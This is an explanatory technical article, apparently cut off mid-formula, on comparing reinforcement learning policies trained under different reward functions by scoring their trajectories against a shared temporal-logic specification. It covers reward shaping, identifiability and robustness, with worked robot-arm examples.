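# Comparing Learned Reward Functions and Policies by a Shared Formal Specification

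## Why returns under different reward functions cannot be compared

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. After every action the program receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the sum of these numbers. Two groups working on the same robot may well write different rewards, or have a second algorithm infer the reward from examples of good behaviour. Each group then has a trained program and a score, but the two scores are in different units. One remedy is to record what each program does and score all the recordings by one formal specification, a formula that states exactly which behaviour counts as correct.

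### States, policies and returns

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, for instance the joint angles of a robot arm and the position of its gripper. An *action* is something the program can do there, such as setting the speed of each joint. A *policy* is a rule, usually a learned one, that chooses an action in each state, sometimes with an element of chance. One execution of a policy is a *rollout*, and it yields a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The *reward function* r attaches a number r(s, a, s′) to every step from a state s, by an action a, to a next state s′. The *return* is the total along the trajectory:

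G = r(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ r(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² r(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less, and with γ = 1 the return is the plain sum of the rewards. Because most rollouts involve chance, researchers judge a policy by its expected return, which they estimate by averaging the returns of many rollouts. A policy is best if no other policy has a higher expected return. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses the same definitions.

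Some tasks go on without end, while others break into *episodes*. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples of episodes. An episode ends when it reaches a terminal state, such as the exit of the maze, or after a fixed number of steps.

### One goal, many reward functions

What a policy learns depends on how the reward function ranks behaviour, and many reward functions give the same ranking with different numbers. The simplest case is multiplying every reward by a positive constant, which scales every return by the same factor, so the best policy stays the best. Stanford's *CS234 ProblemSession2 Solutions* uses this in one exercise. For rewards between 0 and some maximum R, it multiplies every reward by (1 − γ)/R so that every policy's expected return lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, a policy with an expected return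 of 100 now has an expected return of 1, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

Adding a constant c to every reward also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged when all episodes have equal length. In an undiscounted episode of T steps, the return rises by cT whatever the policy does.

The third transformation is less obvious. Designers often want to give a learner hints along the way, such as a small reward for getting closer to the goal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts how this went wrong in a well-known bicycle experiment of 1998, in which the learner rode in circles and collected the progress reward again and again without reaching the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to hints that lack a particular form. The safe form is *potential-based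 shaping*:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number, for instance minus the distance to the goal. The first step of a trajectory adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step, which the discount factor weights by γ, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. This continues at every step, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potential is zero at terminal states, this is −Φ(s₀), which no policy can influence. A robot that starts ten metres from its goal therefore gains exactly 10 in undiscounted return whichever route it takes there, and riding in circles adds nothing. Apart from the scaling and shifting above, no other kind of added term is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies in every environment.

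*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the condition on terminal states to episodes cut off by a time limit, requiring the potential to be zero there as well. Otherwise, a robot that is four metres short of the goal when time runs out has an extra −4 in its return, while one that is two metres short has an extra −2, and these extra terms can change which robot ranks higher.

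Trained policies are rarely optimal, so two reward functions used to compare them should agree on the order of suboptimal policies as well as on the best one. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani et al., 2023) shows that, in finite environments with discounting, two reward functions order all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential-based shaping, and redistribution of reward among an action's possible next states that preserves the action's expected reward.

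### When episodes differ in length

If an agent in a maze receives a reward of −1 at every step, the best policy takes the shortest way out. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, and the best policy then stays in the maze until the time limit.

*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small test environments for algorithms that learn from human data, shows this reversal in two tasks, each with three states. In both, the learner can move between two states until the time limit or enter a terminal state and end the episode. All rewards are +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending early does well on the second task and badly on the first, even if it has learned nothing about either.

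Potential-based shaping with the same potential k in every state adds (γ − 1)k to the reward at each step. In an endless discounted task, adding a constant bonus c is therefore a case of potential-based shaping, with k = c/(γ − 1), as Gleave and colleagues point out. In a task that can end, the potential must be zero at the terminal state, so shaping would have to add c/(1 − γ) at the last step, which is the discounted sum of an endless series of bonuses starting at that step. A constant bonus lacks this final term, so it discourages stopping if it is positive and encourages stopping if it is negative.

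Designers run into this problem in practice. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) forced all rewards to be negative in an aircraft-style landing task, where ending early generally means success. It used positive rewards in two fixed-length tasks, where it describes the choice as arbitrary. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which deals with reward functions generated by a language model, warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer trajectories or a delayed end.

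### A larger number for a worse policy

The reward functions r and r′ = 10r + 3 express the same goal if every episode lasts exactly 200 steps and rewards are not discounted. For example, if policy A is trained on r and earns 40, and policy B is trained on r′ and earns 900, B's return can be converted to r by subtracting the constant's contribution, 3 × 200 = 600, and dividing the remaining 300 by 10. The result is 30, which is lower than A's 40.

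| | Return under r | Return under r′ |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 40 | 1,000 |
| Policy B | 30 | 900 |

A has the higher return in both columns. B looks better only if we compare A's return under its own reward function (40) with B's return under its own (900), which are the returns recorded in the two training logs.

The conversion required knowing the episode length and the formula that links the two rewards. If B's episodes had ended after 100 steps, its return of 900 would have converted to 60 under r, and B would have beaten A. If episode lengths varied, however, the two rewards would no longer express the same goal.

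Dividing each return by the highest return possible under its own reward function does not make the returns comparable, even in this example. If the maximum under r is 50, the maximum under r′ is 1,100, so A reaches 80% of its maximum and B reaches 82%. The constant inflates both B's return and the maximum it is divided by. Subtracting the lowest possible return from both the return and the maximum before dividing would correct this. If the lowest return is 0 under r and 600 under r′, A stays at 80% and B drops to 60%.

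Normalising returns does not make them comparable when the rewards express different goals. For example, one delivery robot might be trained for speed and another to keep its distance from pedestrians. If the first reaches 95% of its maximum return and the second 90%, these percentages measure how far each training run got towards its own goal, not which robot is the better courier. *STARC* (Skalse et al.) cites an earlier result that if two reward functions order policies differently, and neither gives every policy the same return, then they rank some pair of policies in opposite ways. Normalisation doesn't change either ordering, so choosing between those two policies still requires someone to decide which goal counts.

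### Why learned reward functions make it worse

In the example, somebody wrote down both reward functions, so we can read off the conversion between them. A learned reward function is instead inferred from data, such as demonstrations of the task, people's preferences between trajectories, or rankings. These data are compatible with a set of reward functions, and the algorithm returns one of them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows how large this set is for several kinds of data, under the generous assumption that the data are unlimited.

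Demonstrations by a perfect expert narrow down the reward function the least. They show only which actions are best, not how the others compare, so every reward function with the same best actions remains possible. Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with a user who prefers state A to B and B to C. An algorithm that learns the order A, C, B will still send the learner to A, so the mistake goes unnoticed as long as A is reachable. Demonstrations by an imperfect expert provide more information if the expert's errors follow a known rule that makes worse mistakes rarer. They then determine the reward function up to potential-based shaping and the redistribution of reward among next states.

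With preferences, a person sees two trajectories and picks the better one. The usual model takes the probability of picking the second to be

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns and β expresses how reliably the person picks the higher. Only the product β(G₂ − G₁) affects this probability. Add 600 to both returns and it does not move. Multiplying the returns by ten does have an effect: with β = 1, a difference of 0.1 gives the better trajectory a 52% chance, and a difference of 1 gives it 73%. So if β is known, noisy choices fix the scale of the reward. Choices without any noise, oddly enough, contain less information. They show which return is higher and never by how much, and the scale stays open.

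Skalse and colleagues also show that the ambiguity is not inevitable. If people compare fragments of any length, down to single steps, and their noise follows the formula exactly with a known β, then unlimited comparisons determine the reward on every step that can occur. But the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Real data sets are also finite, and real people do not choose by formula. If β is unknown and all the fragments have the same length, r with β = 1 and 10r + 3 with β = 0.1 fit the data equally well. Two training runs on the same preferences could therefore produce exactly the 40 and the 900 in the example.

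The constant that preference data leave undetermined can confuse comparisons, and it can also change which policy is best when episodes vary in length. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this problem in algorithms that learn how much worse each action is than the best one but use the result as a reward. The paper suggests that the problem may be part of the reason researchers so commonly force all episodes to the same length.

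### Measures that all the policies can share

If each policy's own return is useless for the purpose, the comparison needs a measure that applies to all of them. (Distances between reward functions also exist, but they compare the rewards and not the behaviour of the trained policies.)

Policies trained under different reward functions can be compared by choosing one reward function and scoring them all with it. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained simulated walkers with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 for not having fallen, then tested all of them without the bonus. The walkers trained with a bonus of 1 scored much higher than the others. Without a bonus, a basic gait was too hard to discover, and too large a bonus led the algorithm to neglect the rest of the reward. This method works when everyone accepts the chosen reward as a statement of the goal, but people usually turn to learned rewards because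 they have no such statement.

A success rate needs only a yes-or-no test and enough rollouts to apply it to. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) ran two policies for ten trials each on a robot that had to put a slice of bread into a toaster. One policy succeeded every time, and the other had failed to learn the task. A success rate is enough to compare policies this far apart. However, it would not distinguish between two policies that both succeed every time, even if one kept well clear of the toaster and the other nearly hit it.

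Bahrpeyma lists human judgement among the external measures for learned rewards. Human judges can assess qualities that nobody has managed to write down, but watching several hundred rollouts takes time, and it is hard to apply the same standard to all of them.

In their simulated tasks, Li and colleagues called it "meaningless to compare returns on different scales" and scored the trajectories from every training method by *robustness*, a number computed from a formula that specifies the task. Its sign shows whether a trajectory meets the specification, and its size gives the margin. They preferred robustness to either of their hand-written rewards because the meaning of those rewards depended on the choice of coefficients, whereas a robustness above zero guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the formula. A formal specification requires more work beforehand, because the recorded states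 must contain every quantity in the formula and somebody must set the thresholds, such as how close to the goal is close enough. The formula must also describe the task that people care about, and no calculation on the trajectories can check that.

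## How a temporal logic formula scores a trajectory

A temporal logic formula is a statement that is true or false of a whole trajectory. It combines inequalities on the state using words such as "and" and "not", and words such as "always" and "eventually" that specify at which steps the inequalities must hold. Once each inequality has a value, computing the trajectory's robustness requires only sign changes, minima and maxima.

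### Predicates and operators

The smallest part of a formula is a *predicate*, an inequality on the state at a single step, such as "the distance from the gripper to the goal is below 0.2". Its form is f(s) < c, where f computes a number from the state s and c is a threshold. Some papers write f(s) ≥ 0 instead. Moving c to the other side turns one form into the other, except when the two sides are equal.

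"And", "or" and "not" work as in ordinary logic, and "if A then B" is true whenever A is false or B is true. The temporal operators apply to a given step and the steps after it. "Always A" is true at a step if A holds there and at every later step. Speed limits have this form. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) includes one that requires a car's speed to stay below 120 for the first 30 time units. "Eventually A" is true if A holds at the current step or a later one, as in "the bread eventually reaches the toaster". "A until B" is true if B holds at the current step or a later one and A holds at every step before that, as in "keep the gripper closed until the bread is in the slot". A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first step.

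Definitions of "A until B" differ on whether A must still hold at the step where B becomes true. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) distinguishes three versions of the operator. For example, no trajectory can satisfy "keep moving until you have stopped" if both parts must be true at the same step.

Operators can also contain other operators. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that must rise above 10 within 2 time units whenever it drops below −10, which is written "always (if x ≤ −10, then eventually, within 2 time units, x ≥ 10)". The toaster task of Li and colleagues joins four requirements with "and": never touch the table or the toaster, eventually reach the slot, keep the gripper closed until then, and keep it open from the next step on.

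### The rules for robustness

*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) explains the robustness rules by writing "true" as +1 and "false" as −1. "A and B" is then the smaller of the two values, because a single −1 is enough to make it false. "A or B" is the larger, and "not" flips the sign. "Always" is an "and" over all the remaining steps, so it takes the minimum, while "eventually" is an "or" over the same steps and takes the maximum. Robustness uses the same rules but gives each predicate its margin, c − f(s), instead of +1 or −1.

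In the table, ρ(A, t) stands for the robustness of A at step t.

| Formula | True at step t if | Robustness at step t |
|---|---|---|
| f(s) < c | f(s_t) < c | c − f(s_t) |
| not A | A is false | −ρ(A, t) |
| A and B | both are true | the smaller of ρ(A, t) and ρ(B, t) |
| A or B | at least one is true | the larger of ρ(A, t) and ρ(B, t) |
| if A then B | A is false or B is true | the larger of −ρ(A, t) and ρ(B, t) |
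| always A | A is true at t and at every later step | the minimum of ρ(A, t′) over all t′ ≥ t |
| eventually A | A is true at t or at some later step | the maximum of ρ(A, t′) over all t′ ≥ t |
| A until B | B is true at some t′ ≥ t, and A at every step from t to just before t′ | the maximum over t′ of the smaller of ρ(B, t′) and the minimum of ρ(A, ·) before t′ |

In a small example from Li and colleagues, the state is a single number that takes the values 11 and then 5, and the formula is "eventually s < 10". The margins are −1 and 5, and the robustness is the larger of the two, 5.

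"Until" takes a little more work. Suppose a robot has to keep its gripper closed until it reaches the slot, and a run of three steps gives these margins:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper at the slot | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.02 |
| Gripper closed | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.1 |

We try each step as the moment of arrival. Step 0 scores −0.3, as there are no earlier steps to check. Step 1 scores the smaller of −0.1 and 0.05, which is −0.1. Step 2 scores the smallest of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.04, which is 0.02. The best of the three is 0.02, so the robot met the requirement by a small margin. If the gripper had opened one step early, with a margin of −0.04 at step 1, step 2 would have scored −0.04. That would still have been the best of the three, so the overall score would have been negative.

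### What the sign guarantees

A trajectory satisfies a formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. We can check this one operator at a time. An inequality holds if its margin is positive. "And" and "always" require every part to be true, and the minimum they use is positive only if every part is positive. "Or" and "eventually" require at least one true part, and the maximum they use is positive only if at least one part is positive. "Not" flips the sign, just as it swaps true and false. The argument for negative values is the same, with the roles of minimum and maximum reversed.

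A score of zero does not show whether a trajectory satisfies a formula. A gripper exactly 0.2 from the goal fails the requirement "distance below 0.2" and meets its negation, "distance at least 0.2", yet both formulas score 0. Fainekos and Pappas explain that a distance of zero places a point on the boundary of a region but does not show whether the boundary belongs to the region. A trajectory that satisfies a formula can therefore score zero or more, and one that violates it can score zero or less.

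### A worked example on five steps

In one of their simulated tasks, Li and colleagues had a robot arm move its gripper to a goal while avoiding two obstacles. Their specification is "eventually always within 0.2 of the goal, and always clear of the obstacles". With a single obstacle, a run of five steps might look like this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
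| Goal margin (0.2 − distance) | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Clearance from obstacle | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The clearance is the distance to the obstacle's centre minus the obstacle's radius. The predicate "clear" holds when the clearance is above zero, so the clearance is the predicate's margin.

In the goal part, the inner operator, "always", gives each step the lowest goal margin from that step to the end. Because the margins rise throughout the run, these minima are the margins themselves: −0.8, −0.4, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. "Eventually" then takes the largest, 0.15. The obstacle part is a plain "always", so its score is the lowest clearance, 0.08. "And" takes the smaller of 0.15 and 0.08, so the robustness of the run is 0.08.

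The run satisfies the specification, and its score comes from step 2, where the gripper passes closest to the obstacle. If the gripper had instead gone 0.02 into the obstacle at that step, the robustness would have been −0.02, however well it finished. (Li and colleagues let the simulated gripper enter obstacles during training, so such values do occur.)

### How far the trajectory could move

Robustness can also be read as a distance. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) describes the ideal quantity as how much noise one could add to a trajectory before the verdict on it changes. Fainekos and Pappas call this the *robustness degree*. It is the distance from the trajectory to the nearest one with the opposite verdict, negated if the trajectory violates the formula. The distance between two trajectories is the largest gap between them at any one step.

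The robustness degree is rarely practical to compute. For finite trajectories, Fainekos and Pappas describe an exact method that checks every sequence of true and false values for the predicates. With two predicates and 200 steps, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ such sequences. The min/max rules need only a few passes over the recorded states, and Fainekos and Pappas proved that, when each predicate's margin is a distance, the result never exceeds the robustness degree in absolute value. A result of 0.08 then guarantees that the verdict stays the same if every state moves by less than 0.08, and it may stay the same under larger changes too.

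The estimate can be smaller than the true distance because of how "or" is scored. Fainekos and Pappas take a signal that stays at 0 and a formula that requires it, at every moment, to lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Each alternative has a margin of 1 at 0, so the robustness is 1. But a signal that leaves one range may still be inside the other, and together they cover everything between −2 and 2, so the true distance is 2. In a more extreme example, the formula is "always (x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0)". No signal can violate it, yet a signal that stays at 0 has a robustness of 0. "Eventually" can cause the same shortfall, since it is an "or" over time. The estimate is exact if the trajectory satisfies a formula built from predicates or their negations using only "and" and "always", or violates one built from them using only "or" and "eventually".

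All this assumes that a predicate's margin is the distance from the current state to the nearest state where the predicate's truth value changes. Many useful predicates have other margins. For example, "distance below 0.2" and "squared distance below 0.04" are true at exactly the same states, but a gripper 0.1 from the goal has a margin of 0.1 under the first and 0.03 under the second. Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2013), in *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models*, therefore treat the function inside a predicate as part of the specification, so changing the function changes the formula and its robustness. For arbitrary functions, Donzé and Maler give a weaker guarantee. If the robustness is r, the verdict holds as long as the value of every predicate function changes by less than |r| at every moment. How far the robot can move within that limit depends on the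 functions.

The five-step example meets the stricter condition. Moving the gripper changes its distance from the goal or the obstacle by at most the distance moved, so no displacement below 0.08 can change whether the trajectory satisfies the formula. The estimate is also exact here, because moving the gripper 0.08 straight towards the obstacle at step 2 would bring it into contact.

Interpreting robustness as a distance accounts for changes in position but not in timing. Donzé and Maler compare signals that must be positive at some point before a deadline. One is positive for most of the allowed time, and another only just before the deadline. Both have the same robustness because they reach the same peak, although a slight delay would make the second one fail. They define a separate time robustness for such cases. The distance is also measured against every altered trajectory, including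 ones that no robot could carry out.

Even so, the guarantee can help to transfer results from a simulator to a real machine. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, show that if a real trajectory stays within Δ of the simulated one at every step, its robustness is at most Δ lower. In one of their examples, a small self-driving car drives along a corridor, and a run whose closest distance to a wall is 1 metre has a robustness of 1. If the real car never strays more than 0.3 metres from that path, its robustness is at least 0.7. But the bound is only useful if the two trajectories stay close. Cleaveland and colleagues also compared two simulations of the car with different models of its distance sensor. For each of six trained controllers, the trajectories drifted apart by more than 2.5 in the worst case, which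 is too far to guarantee that a run with a robustness of 1 would still avoid the walls.

### Signal temporal logic and its variant for finite episodes

The two logics in this comparison are *signal temporal logic* (STL) and *truncated linear temporal logic* (TLTL). They share the min/max rules and differ mainly in how they treat time.

STL grew out of the analysis of physical systems such as electronic circuits, and its operators have time windows. "Eventually" with the window [1, 2] means "at some moment between 1 and 2 time units from now", and takes its maximum over that window only. "Always" takes its minimum over its window. Both operators can be defined using "until": "eventually A" is "true until A", and "always A" is "not eventually not A". *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) still uses much the same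 logic, applying it to signals recorded in discrete steps, with a window on each temporal operator.

Li and colleagues designed TLTL because they found these time windows inconvenient for robot learning. Their example is a robot that must open a fridge, place a bottle of beer on a shelf and close the door. How long each action takes matters little. In STL, as they describe it, the designer must set a time limit for every action. If a limit is too short for the robot's motors, the robot may find no policy that satisfies the formula, even though it could complete the task with more time. TLTL operators don't require time windows. They apply until the end of the trajectory, whatever its length, and a designer can add a time limit if needed.

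TLTL also has an operator "A then B", which is true if A holds at least once before a step at which B holds. Li and colleagues used it for a task where the gripper had to visit three goals in a fixed order. "Then" alone allows an extra early visit to the later goal, so they added "until" clauses that forbid it.

Zhang and colleagues also use STL, but they allow windows with no upper end and cut every window off where the recording stops. This brings their version of STL closer to TLTL, because on a finite trajectory an "always" without a window covers the same steps in both. When comparing policies, whether the logic is called STL or TLTL matters less than how it handles a window that extends past the end of a rollout.

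Cleaveland and colleagues define the *length* of a formula with bounded windows as the duration of the shortest recording that can determine whether it is true. If "eventually" has the window [0, 10] and contains an "always" with the window [0, 15], the formula needs 25 time units of recording. Shorter runs can be scored by cutting the windows off where the recording ends, but the score may be misleading. By convention, the minimum over an empty window is plus infinity and the maximum is minus infinity. Suppose a car must keep its speed below 120 between times 10 and 20, but a crash ends the recording at time 8. The window is then empty, so the car's score for keeping to the speed limit is plus infinity.

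### "Eventually always" on a trajectory that ends

On a finite trajectory, only the last step affects the score of "eventually always within 0.2 of the goal", the goal part of the five-step example. The wording seems to require the gripper to reach the goal and stay there, and Li and colleagues paraphrase it as "eventually always stay at goal". Let m₀, m₁, …, m_n be the margins of any condition at steps 0 to n, where n is the last step.

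1. For every starting step t, the minimum of m_t, …, m_n is at most m_n, because m_n is one of the values.
2. For t = n, the minimum is m_n itself, so the largest of these minima is m_n.

This is why the goal part scored 0.15, the margin at step 4. Suppose a second run has goal distances of 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.05 and the same clearances as the first. It spends one step near the goal instead of three, yet it also scores 0.15 on the goal part and 0.08 overall. Likewise, in Li and colleagues' 200-step simulated task, a gripper that reached a spot at the last step would have the same goal score as one that had waited there since step 50.

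"Always eventually" also scores m_n. From every step, the best margin still to come is at least m_n, and at the last step it is exactly m_n, so the minimum over all steps is m_n. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) states the equivalence for true-or-false evaluation, where "always eventually" and "eventually always" both mean that the condition holds at the last step of a finite trajectory. The two formulas differ only on infinite trajectories. For example, a lamp that blinks forever is "always eventually" on but not "eventually always" on.

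Adding time windows to the formula restores the requirement to stay near the goal. Bartocci and colleagues use a formula of this kind for a chemical reaction, where the number of molecules of one substance must reach at least 300 within 10 time units and then stay there for another 15. We could require the gripper to be near the goal at some step no later than step 2, and at the two steps after it. This gives three possible starting steps, each with its own three-step window. The lowest goal margins in the first run's windows are −0.8, −0.4 and 0.05, so the goal part now scores 0.05, the highest of the three. That is below the obstacle part's 0.08, so the robustness of the whole run drops to 0.05. The second run scores −0.8, −0.7 and −0.5 in the three windows, so its robustness is −0.5 and the two runs are no longer tied.

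The drawback is that someone has to choose a deadline and a duration, which TLTL was meant to make unnecessary. The rollouts must also last long enough. If a run ends at step 2 and the evaluation truncates its time windows there, a gripper that reaches the goal at that step satisfies the formula without having stayed at the goal.

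## Scoring differently trained policies against one specification

Robustness assigns a number to any trajectory, whatever reward its policy was trained on. This makes it suitable for *rescoring*, which means measuring a trajectory by something other than that reward.

### The procedure

1. Fix the specification. Write down the formula, its thresholds and time windows, and a rule for rollouts that end early.
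2. Train each policy on its own reward function. To isolate the effect of the reward, keep the learning algorithm and the amount of training the same.
3. Run every policy under matched conditions, with the same starting states, time limit and rules for ending an episode. Record every quantity that appears in the formula.
4. Compute the robustness of every recorded trajectory.
5. Summarise the scores of each policy, for instance by the average robustness or by the *satisfaction rate*, the share of rollouts that meet the specification.
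6. Compare the summaries.

The specification is written first because people who have watched the rollouts can easily and unintentionally choose thresholds that favour the policy they prefer. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it back on the table. Two called the run a failure and the third called it a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the behaviour's designer write detailed criteria in advance and that someone else do the evaluation.

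They also show why the conditions must match. Two of their policies folded shirts on a real robot, with five runs from each of five starting arrangements of the shirt, and succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth, so testing one policy on the easy arrangements and the other on the hard ones would have made two similar policies look very different. Results also changed after the room was reorganised: the first policy failed in all eight new runs, although it had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 from the same arrangements. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore advise alternating between policies within one session, without telling the evaluator which policy is running. In a simulator, reusing the same random numbers is enough to match the starting states.

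A fair comparison also gives each policy the same number of attempts. *TGPO* (2025), which trains policies on STL tasks, gives each competing method ten attempts from every starting state and keeps the trajectory with the highest robustness. Its own method gets one attempt, chosen without regard to robustness. This puts the paper's own method at a disadvantage, but a best-of-ten score doesn't describe a typical run, and it helps erratic policies more than consistent ones.

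The scoring in step 4 is automatic once the right signals are available. Kress-Gazit and colleagues scored six policies for pushing a bowl against the requirement that the gripper stay above a certain height whenever it touches something. They computed the height from the arm's joint positions but needed a sensor on the gripper to detect contact. The procedure is the same even though these policies learned by imitating human demonstrations and had no reward function.

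The comparison can use more than one number per trajectory. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes four: whether the trajectory satisfies the formula, whether it does so with a guaranteed tolerance to time shifts, its ordinary robustness, and its time robustness. The paper uses them to compare policies from two formulations of the same problem and finds no statistically significant difference.

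### Learning curves and finished policies

To rescore policies during training, researchers can compute the robustness of each trajectory the learner already produces and plot the average against the amount of training. This *learning curve* shows how fast a method improves. After training, they can freeze each policy and score fresh rollouts to measure how well the final policy satisfies the specification.

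A policy's success rate over training can differ from its success rate once training ends. Suppose policy A fails in its first 500 training episodes and succeeds in the next 500, while policy B succeeds in every second episode throughout. Both have a 50% success rate over training, but the finished A always succeeds, while the finished B still fails half the time. Training trajectories also contain random exploratory actions, which a designer would normally switch off before using the policy.

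### Two simulated arm tasks

Scoring differently trained policies against one specification goes back at least to Li and colleagues. They wanted to know whether robustness makes a better training reward than the rewards people usually write by hand, but they couldn't compare the learning curves directly because the rewards were in different units.

Their simulated arm moves in a plane and has three joints. Its state consists of eight numbers (three joint angles, three joint velocities and the position of the gripper), and an action sets the three joint velocities, to which the simulator adds random noise. In the first task the gripper must reach a goal and avoid two obstacles. Let d be its distance to the goal, d₁ and d₂ its distances to the centres of the obstacles, and r₁ and r₂ their radii. Li and colleagues compared three rewards:

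- The discrete reward pays 5 at every step with d ≤ 0.2, −2 at every step inside an obstacle, and 0 otherwise.
- The continuous reward pays −c₁d + c₂(d₁ + d₂) at every step, with coefficients c₁ and c₂ that the designer must choose.
- The robustness reward pays once, at the end of the episode. As in the five-step example, but with two obstacles, it is the smallest of three values: 0.2 − d at the last step, and the lowest values of d₁ − r₁ and d₂ − r₂ during the episode.

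An episode lasts 200 steps. A gripper that reaches the goal after 50 steps and stays there for the other 150 earns 750 under the discrete reward. Its robustness cannot exceed 0.2, because 0.2 − d is at most 0.2.

The discrete reward can also favour behaviour that the specification forbids. The simulated gripper can pass through obstacles, and ten steps inside one reduce the return by 20. If the shortcut brings the gripper to the goal five steps earlier, it adds 25, so the run through the obstacle has the higher return despite its negative robustness.

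In the second task the gripper must visit a red, a green and a blue goal in that order and avoid three obstacles, with 500 steps per episode. The discrete reward now pays 5 for visiting the goals in the right order, −5 for the wrong order and −2 inside an obstacle. The continuous reward is

−c₁d_next + c₂(d_j + d_k) + c₃(d₁ + d₂ + d₃),

where d_next is the distance to the goal that is due next, d_j and d_k are the distances to the other two goals, and the last three distances belong to the obstacles. To know which goal is due, Li and colleagues had to add a record of past visits to the state.

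The specification for this task requires the three visits in order and forbids early visits, collisions, and returning to a goal. Taken literally, the ban on returning means that if the gripper is within 0.2 of a goal at one step, it must be outside that radius at the next step and for the rest of the episode. A gripper that spends three steps inside the radius while passing through a goal violates the formula. Even a perfect run scores low. If its closest step to a goal is at distance 0.15 and its second closest is at 0.25, both margins are 0.05, and the robustness can be no higher. A run that most people would call a success may therefore score slightly below zero.

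To isolate the effect of the reward, Li and colleagues trained every policy with the same algorithm, *relative entropy policy search* (REPS). In each iteration, REPS samples a batch of trajectories from the current policy and weights each in proportion to exp(R/η), where R is its return. It then moves the policy towards the weighted average of those trajectories. The number η controls how much more weight the best trajectories get, and REPS recalculates it from the returns in each iteration to limit how far the policy changes to a set amount.

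REPS suits this comparison because the units of a reward do not affect what it learns. Multiplying all returns by ten also multiplies the calculated η by ten, so the weights stay the same. Adding a constant to all returns multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to one. The units do still change the plotted returns.

Li and colleagues also trained policies on the discrete and continuous hand-written rewards with a step-based version of REPS. This version recomputes the weights at each step from the reward still to come, which usually makes learning less noisy. It needs a reward at every step, which the hand-written rewards provide, but robustness can only be computed from the complete trajectory. For the continuous rewards, they also ran a grid search over the coefficients and reported the best outcome. Each task thus had five training set-ups: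 robustness with the episode-based algorithm, and each hand-written reward with both versions.

Training ran for 200 iterations in the first task and 500 in the second. The paper's text gives 30 trajectories per iteration, but the results figure's caption gives 20, so each training run in the first task used either 6,000 or 4,000 trajectories. Li and colleagues repeated every set-up with four *training seeds*, random starting points that lead the same method to different policies. They then computed the robustness of the trajectories from the discrete and continuous rewards and plotted the mean and variance for all five set-ups on one scale.

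| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One goal, two obstacles | Three goals in order, three obstacles |
| Steps per episode | 200 | 500 |
| Iterations | 200 | 500 |
| Robustness reward | Best result | Best result by a considerable margin |
| Continuous reward | Comparable when well tuned | Clearly worse |
| Discrete reward | Worse than robustness | Learned no useful policy |

Li and colleagues say the discrete reward failed in the second task because it is rarely nonzero. The step-based algorithm improved results only slightly, so the noisier version of REPS did not cause the hand-written rewards' disadvantage.

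The ranking in the second task is clear, but the size of the differences is hard to judge because the paper presents the results as curves and in words, without final values or satisfaction rates. All the curves come from trajectories collected during training, and only the top-ranked policy had the advantage of being trained on the quantity plotted.

### The toaster

In the second experiment, a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, had to put a slice of bread into a toaster. One arm had to learn where to move and when to open its gripper. The state had 21 dimensions, including the gripper's position and orientation, which cameras tracked, and its opening on a scale from 0 (closed) to 100. The bread was not tracked, so the specification describes only the gripper and uses opening at the right place as a proxy for delivering the slice.

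The hand-written competitor paid, at every step,

−c₁d_slot + c₂d_toaster − c₃|p − p*|,

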